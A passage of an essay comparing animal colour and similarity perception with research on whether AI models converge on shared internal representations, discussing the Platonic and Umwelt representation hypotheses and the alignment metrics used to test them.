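Mistakes are also hard to explain if perception has no independent features to get right. The natural explanation for why bats crashed into walls they had detected, for example, is that they misjudged something about the walls. According to the commentary *Back to representationalism*, Palacios, Escobar and Céspedes later proposed adding a weak form of representation to the theory, partly to account for misperception and for how perceivers can compare their experiences. This makes the theory more plausible, but also brings it closer to the views it was meant to replace.

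### Real colours and useful categories

Byrne and Hilbert hold that colours are properties of surfaces. Many surfaces that reflect light differently look the same to a human, so Byrne and Hilbert identify each colour with a *type* of reflectance, a set of different ways of reflecting light. A surface's reflectance belongs to infinitely many such sets, so bees and humans can perceive different colours in one petal without either being wrong. On this view, rubies would have had their colour even if humans had never evolved.

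Mohan Matthen agrees that different species can all be right, but gives the perceiver a larger role. In a commentary on Byrne and Hilbert's paper, Matthen argues that visual processing creates colour categories, and that a choice of categories can be useful or useless but not true or false. Two people who disagree about whether beer is food may mean different things by "food". Once the meaning is clear, whether beer counts is a matter of fact. In the same way, a pigeon's categories and a human's can both capture objective truths. Matthen calls this pluralistic realism.

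The two sides disagree about what experience represents. Matthen objects that nobody learns anything about reflectance just by looking at a tomato. Byrne and Hilbert answer that you can believe something about the morning star without realizing that it is Venus. I think this reply works, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether similarity spaces fit natural kinds.

The main problem with Byrne and Hilbert's view here is that it makes real properties too easy to find. Any set of reflectances is a type, even a random one, so showing that an animal detects a type is almost no evidence about whether the animal groups things well. Byrne and Hilbert accept that the types humans see as colours matter only to sciences that study human perceivers.

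The spacing between colours is also a problem for their view. Purple looks more like blue than like green, but typical reflectance curves for the three don't obviously explain why. Byrne and Hilbert's explanation is that people see purple and blue things as sharing some amount of a bluish component. They insist that this component is a physical property that doesn't depend on perceivers, but when they sketch what it might be, they identify it by how strongly light would stimulate the three human cones. A different spacing based on another animal's cones would be equally justified.

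Matthen's view has the opposite weakness, because it does not explain why categories are useful. A category that helps a bee find nectar is useful because certain petals and nectar occur together, which is the kind of regularity the shared structure view appeals to. Matthen also applies the view to small differences between people. Allen warns that if each person's colours are correct by their own standard, it becomes hard to say that anyone misperceives colour, and some people surely do.

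### Dimensions, neighbours and coarse categories

Whether two species share a similarity space depends partly on what counts as sharing. They share dimensions if stimuli vary along the same properties in both species' spaces. They share neighbours if the stimuli closest to a given one are the same for both, and they share coarse categories if both sort stimuli into the same main groups. Species can share any one of these without sharing the others.

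For example, suppose a fish and a bird both perceive three larvae (A, B and C) and three pebbles (D, E and F). The fish places them on a scale of electrical properties and the bird places them on a scale of colour:

| Object | Position for the fish | Position for the bird |
|---|---|---|
| Larva A | 10 | 10 |
| Larva B | 9 | 7 |
| Larva C | 7 | 9 |
| Pebble D | 3 | 3 |
| Pebble E | 2 | 0 |
| Pebble F | 0 | 2 |

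The fish and the bird compare objects on different dimensions, but both separate larvae from pebbles. Among the larvae, A looks most like B to the fish and most like C to the bird. Across all 15 pairs of objects, the distances in the two animals' maps correlate at 0.74. Among the six pairs made up of two larvae or two pebbles, the correlation is −1, because the pairs that look most alike to the fish look least alike to the bird.

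A high correlation between two species can therefore come entirely from coarse categories. This may partly explain why monkey and human brains matched fairly well across all the pictures but not among human faces.

Two species can judge similarity by different properties and still sort things into the same groups, so a difference in dimensions is only weak evidence against shared structure. Shared dimensions are also weak evidence for shared structure if the species inherited the same receptors, or if any receptor would respond to the same property, as may be true of the carbon chain length of odor molecules.

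If two distantly related animals with different senses and tasks agreed about which larvae were most alike, even when the differences between larvae affected neither animal's behaviour, their tasks couldn't explain the agreement. This could be strong evidence against the view that selection fits similarity to local tasks. Disagreement about coarse categories would be evidence against the view that selection fits similarity to kinds all species share, particularly if an animal could tell larvae from pebbles but still treated some larvae as more like pebbles than like other larvae.

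The evidence for shared coarse categories is better than the evidence for shared neighbours, but much of it comes from mammals or from animals that people trained. A stronger test would use things whose natural groups differ from the groups that call for the same response. Suppose one kind of berry is safe for a bird, a second kind is equally safe but differs from the first in many ways, and a third is poisonous only when it has a pale spot. Local tuning predicts that the bird will treat the first two kinds alike and separate spotted from unspotted berries of the third, whereas shared structure predicts that it will group the berries by kind. Researchers would have to test young birds that had never eaten the berries, because an experienced bird could have learned which ones were safe whatever its original sense of similarity.

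## What animal senses suggest about whether AI systems represent the world alike

AI researchers disagree about whether systems that learn from different data come to treat the same things as similar. Some think capable AI models are all converging on a single way of representing the world, while others doubt this, citing the senses of bees, bats and ticks.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers called a representation. These lists can be treated as points in a similarity space, where more similar things are closer together. In a language model, for example, "dog" is usually closer to "cat" than to "jellyfish". The numbers mean different things in different networks, so researchers compare the similarities instead, as neuroscientists did with monkey and human brains. Two networks have high representational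 alignment if their similarities between the same things closely match.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who know the objects outside only by their shadows. In this analogy, pictures and text are two sets of shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at the same model of the world.

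Huh and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument about an idealized world made up of separate events. Some common training methods push a network towards a particular measure of similarity:

*similarity(a, b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))]*

*P(a)* and *P(b)* are the probabilities of events *a* and *b*, and *P(a, b)* is the probability that they occur close together. The similarity is 0 if the events are unrelated. If they occur together four times as often as they would by chance, the similarity is log 4, or about 1.4.

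Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and no two events produce the same picture or sentence. Then two pictures occur together as often as the two matching sentences, so a vision model and a language model should learn the same similarities.

Animal senses don't meet this condition, because two flowers that look different to a bee may look the same to a human. Huh and colleagues accept that two models can't fully converge if they get different information. They suggest that the amount of information the inputs share limits how closely the models can align.

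They also found that networks trained on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and so does a map based on which colours occur together in photographs. This is limited evidence about the world, because people wrote the text and ordinary cameras record colour to suit human eyes. Photographs from a camera with sensors matched to a bee's three receptor types might produce a different map.

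### Why shared concepts would matter

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, is the claim that a few high-level variables can summarize the physical world well, and that many kinds of mind will find roughly the same ones. This description comes from *An ontology of representations limits of universality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong.

Wentworth's mathematical version concerns "natural latents", which meet two conditions. You can work out the latent from any one part of a system, and once you know it, looking at one part tells you almost nothing more about the others. A tree's species is a rough example. One leaf may be enough to identify the species, and once you know the species, that leaf tells you little more about what another will look like. According to Wentworth's theorem, minds with different models of the same data can translate such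 latents into each other's terms. The essay accepts the mathematics but doubts that it shows that most important features of the world are natural latents.

If AI models shared our concepts, it would be easier to find out what they had learned and to give them goals. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes a hypothetical AI meant to produce as many diamonds as possible. Its designers would need to find the part of its world model that represents diamonds, but a program can predict its observations well without having any part they would recognize as "diamond".

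High alignment wouldn't completely solve this problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, point out that if an internal state responds both to dogs and to horses in bad light, measuring alignment can't show whether it represents dogs or something broader. They think researchers also need to look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

### Counting shared neighbours

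Huh and colleagues mainly measured alignment by counting shared neighbours. For each item *i*, they found the *k* nearest items in each model's space and calculated:

*score for i = (number of neighbours in both sets) / k*

The alignment is the average over all items. It is 1 if each item's neighbours are the same in both models and 0 if they never overlap.

The fish and bird from the previous section show how much the alignment depends on *k*. The fish placed larvae A, B and C at 10, 9 and 7 on its scale, and pebbles D, E and F at 3, 2 and 0. The bird placed A to F at 10, 7, 9, 3, 0 and 2. If *k* is 2, each larva's neighbours are the other two larvae for both animals, and each pebble's neighbours are the other two pebbles, so the alignment is 1. If *k* is 1, the positions are the same but the animals differ on the nearest neighbour of every object, so the alignment is 0. For example, the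 nearest neighbour of A is B for the fish and C for the bird.

Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models, with *k* set to 10. Better language models tended to match the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only 0.16. Unrelated models would score about 0.01, so the match was well above chance but far from complete. In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also had more similar representations.

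### From a thousand pictures to 15 million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so this is a fairly coarse test. If the collection contains only a few cars, both models may pick the same ones because nothing else is close.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with up to 15 million image-caption pairs. When the set includes more cars, a vision model may match a photo of a car to another taken from the same angle, while a language model may match the car's caption to one about the same make.

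| Collection | Neighbours counted | Alignment between an image model and a text model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 10 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 10 | 0.008 |
| 1,024 pairs | 1 | 0.058 |
| 15 million pairs | 1 | 0.001 |

Matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a strict test, so some fall in agreement was likely. But pairs of models that used the same kind of data still scored 0.35–0.62 in the larger collections. The image and text models also still agreed when *k* was always 1% of the collection. They seem to share broad groups but arrange the items within them differently.

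Koepke and colleagues then looked at 55 language models, including recent ones. Models that did better on tests of reasoning and knowledge did not match the vision model more closely, although the original trend partly held on two simpler language tests. The comparison requires access to a model's internal activity, so it leaves out closed models.

Short captions might explain the gap between image and text models, because they omit most of what a picture shows. Longer captions narrowed the gap, but the improvement mostly stopped at 100–250 words. Koepke and colleagues compared all the distances between pictures from 1,000 categories and found that agreement between image and text models was 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Within single categories, it was 77–85%. The result within categories fits poorly with the idea that image and text models share only coarse structure,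 though the overall gap is still large.

How much agreement a study finds also depends partly on which pictures the researchers choose, as in the experiments with pigeons and monkeys. Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, found that pictures on which vision models agreed produced up to twice as much alignment with language models as pictures on which they disagreed.

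### Correcting for chance

Some measures of alignment rise as models get larger even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Larger models represent each item with a longer list of numbers, and long lists are more likely to look related by accident. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a larger model has more opportunities to match by chance.

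To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, then measured the alignment again. They repeated this many times and set a threshold *τ* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceeded. The corrected score, for a measure with a maximum of 1, is:

*corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)*

Anything below the threshold counts as 0. If *τ* is 0.4, an observed score of 0.7 becomes 0.5, and one of 0.35 becomes 0.

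Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, a common measure that compares the overall layout of two spaces had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's capability. The correction reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed at about 0.85. They therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall layout.

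The study used the original 1,024 pairs, so "near" means within the closest 1%. Its result is compatible with the finding that agreement collapses at finer scales.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) argues that the more important contrast is between which items are related and how far apart they are. To measure relations across the whole space, the paper connects all the items in each model with the shortest possible network of links and counts the links two models share. The fish's network runs F–E–D–C–B–A and the bird's runs E–F–D–B–C–A, so they share two of their five links, E–F and B–C.

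This measure also rose with capability after the correction, and across the 204 pairs it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the count of shared neighbours. But the two measures are not very independent, because the shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour and so contains a lot of local information.

You and colleagues then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight the more the two models disagreed about its length:

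*weight = exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ)*

Here *d₁* and *d₂* are the link's lengths in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and *τ* now sets how strict the rule is. With *τ* at 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces the weight to about 0.39. At that setting, the models kept 39% of their original score for shared neighbours and 35% for shared links. With *τ* at 0.01, they kept less than 6% of either. A stricter rule necessarily lowers the scores, but the advantage of larger models also shrank, which is more informative. Larger models are more alike in which things they represent as related, but there is much less evidence that they are alike in how similar they represent those things to be.

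### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, use animal senses to argue for a different explanation of why representations align. They extend Uexküll's idea of the Umwelt to AI models, whose "world" depends on their design, their data and the tasks they learn. On this view, two systems represent things alike to the extent that they face the same constraints, so each may solve its own problem well without there being a single best solution.

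Bosch and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring this view. The first is that species differ in systematic, adaptive ways. If every system were heading for the same ideal, these differences should look like random errors. Networks also differ systematically from people. For example, many vision models rely more on texture to recognize objects, while people rely more on shape.

The second reason is that most of the models researchers have compared reflect human choices. People took the photographs, named the categories and designed the networks, often with the human brain in mind. These models could resemble one another, and resemble people, even if there are other good ways to represent the world.

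Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, make a similar point with dragons. The word for "dragon" is close to the words for "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese models, but dragons don't exist, so the models can't have learned this from real ones. Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure and attribute it to patterns in how people experience the world.

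The argument about human-centred data seems stronger than the argument from animals. Differences between species are clearly systematic, but they aren't necessarily adaptive. Two of Bosch and colleagues' examples are doubtful, since nobody is sure why mantis shrimps have so many receptor types, and bees' ultraviolet vision evolved before flowers did.

The Platonic hypothesis allows for differences that are not random errors. Huh and colleagues expect systems with unequal information to represent the world differently. Their argument, they say, applies only to systems that perform well on many tasks, so it would not apply to a tick.

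Bosch and colleagues allow that some representations may be universal, and suggest that sight, touch, whiskers and echolocation can all reveal a solid obstacle. They disagree with the Platonic view about how common and important such representations are. They also accept that overlapping constraints can lead unrelated systems to the same solution, as when light receptors evolved more than once.

### The case for convergence

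The best reply to the argument from animals is that animals lack the very things that should make AI models converge. Huh and colleagues describe three pressures:

1. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. The fish's map and the bird's map are equally good for separating larvae from pebbles, but if both animals also had to predict how each larva would grow, one map might fail.
2. Larger models can represent more possibilities, so they are more likely to find the best solution if there is one.
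3. Networks tend to prefer simple solutions, and this preference may be stronger in larger networks.

A bee has a small brain, a short life and a limited set of tasks. An AI model can learn from far more examples than any animal encounters, and its developers can make it larger. The differences between species might therefore result from learners being small and specialized, in which case they would be weak evidence about very capable models.

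Bosch and colleagues predict that a bee with more brain capacity and more data would still not have human representations, because its other constraints would remain. This seems right if the bee keeps its eyes, since no amount of experience would let it see deep red. The outcome is less clear if the bee also gains a red receptor and has to do everything people do. The convergence view is mainly about this second case, which can't be tested with any living species.

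It is also unclear whether AI models represent the world more alike as they get larger. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment between language and vision models levelled off on several tests as the language models improved, which is evidence against steady convergence between text and images. But they kept the vision models fixed, apart from trying four sizes of one model, and left scaling both types together for future work.

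Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) quotes Phillip Isola, the senior researcher on the original paper, who thinks science should look for what systems have in common because this explains more than their differences do. Alexei Efros, who worked with Koepke, replies that people visit art museums instead of just reading the catalogue. Both can be right, since you can learn from either a catalogue or a painting that there is a horse in the picture, but only the painting shows exactly how it looks.

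### How far the comparison with species goes

Most of the explanations for differences between species have some counterpart in AI, but none of the matches is exact.

| Explanation in animals | Closest counterpart in AI | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Receptors | The kind of data, such as photographs or text | Developers can add a new kind of data in the next version |
| Tasks | What the model learns to predict or do | General models learn many tasks, most of which people chose |
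| Energy and space | Computing power and model size | Developers can often increase both |
| Inheritance | Shared designs, data and earlier models | Developers can start again from scratch |
| Flowers that evolved to suit bees | Captions written to match pictures | People write captions on purpose |

The comparison with inheritance may be the most useful. The 204 pairs of models are related, like bee species that inherited their receptors from one ancestor, because they combine only 12 language models with 17 vision models. The language models also belong to just three families, and models within a family usually share much of their design and data. Agreement among these pairs is therefore weaker evidence for convergence than agreement among 204 independent pairs would be.

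Language models learn from billions of sentences that already contain human judgements about which things belong together, and animals have no close counterpart to this. A model can therefore group things as people do without having derived the grouping independently, so agreement between language models and people is less surprising than agreement between a bat and a monkey would be.

Animals and AI models also differ in how errors shape them, which weakens the comparison. Natural selection can remove a distinction that isn't useful enough to justify the energy it takes. Training instead adjusts a model to reduce its errors on a chosen task, and the model may keep a useless distinction because doing so takes few resources. AI models might therefore have more of the world's structure in common with each other than animals do, including parts that no animal needs.

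### Models with other senses

Bosch and colleagues suggest testing their hypothesis by training models on a much wider range of data, designs and tasks, including smell and echolocation. Researchers could then see which models form clusters, and whether some resemble mice or other animals more than people. If models with very different constraints still ended up in one cluster, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

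An odour map that a neural network learned from human descriptions also helped predict responses in insects and mice, which suggests that some of the map's useful structure extends beyond people. Computer programs have identified plants from bat-like echoes, but that doesn't show that they group plants as a bat would.

Models of molecules and materials use data further removed from human senses. The Decoder's *Scientific AI models trained on different data are learning the same internal* reports that Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers compared 59 scientific models and found similar representations of molecules, materials and proteins. Their inputs were as different as strings of letters and three-dimensional positions of atoms. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* describes a similar result for seven models that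 represent atoms' surroundings.

Agreement between models about molecules is better evidence for shared structure than agreement about captioned photographs, because a molecule's structure doesn't depend on what people find similar. But the models still have related tasks, and people chose the molecules and built the instruments that measured them. Atoms may also be an easy case, since the same physical laws apply to all of them, and there may be less shared structure to find in flowers or faces.

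*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) tests models that learn to predict how a visual environment will change. It reports evidence that their representations converge, within limits that depend on a model's design. Learning to predict might make models' representations more alike than learning to sort pictures does, because a model that predicts has to track whatever affects what happens next.

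A more direct test could present several networks with the same meadow through different simulated senses. One might receive light through a bee's receptors, another through a human's, and a third only echoes. Researchers could first train each network to find food, then add many other tasks while making the networks larger. If the networks increasingly represented the same individual flowers as most alike, including among flowers that called for the same response, that would support convergence. If they shared only the distinction between flowers and leaves, and more training didn't bring them closer, that would favor the Umwelt hypothesis. Researchers could also change the senses, tasks and network size separately to see which caused the difference, something rarely possible with living species.
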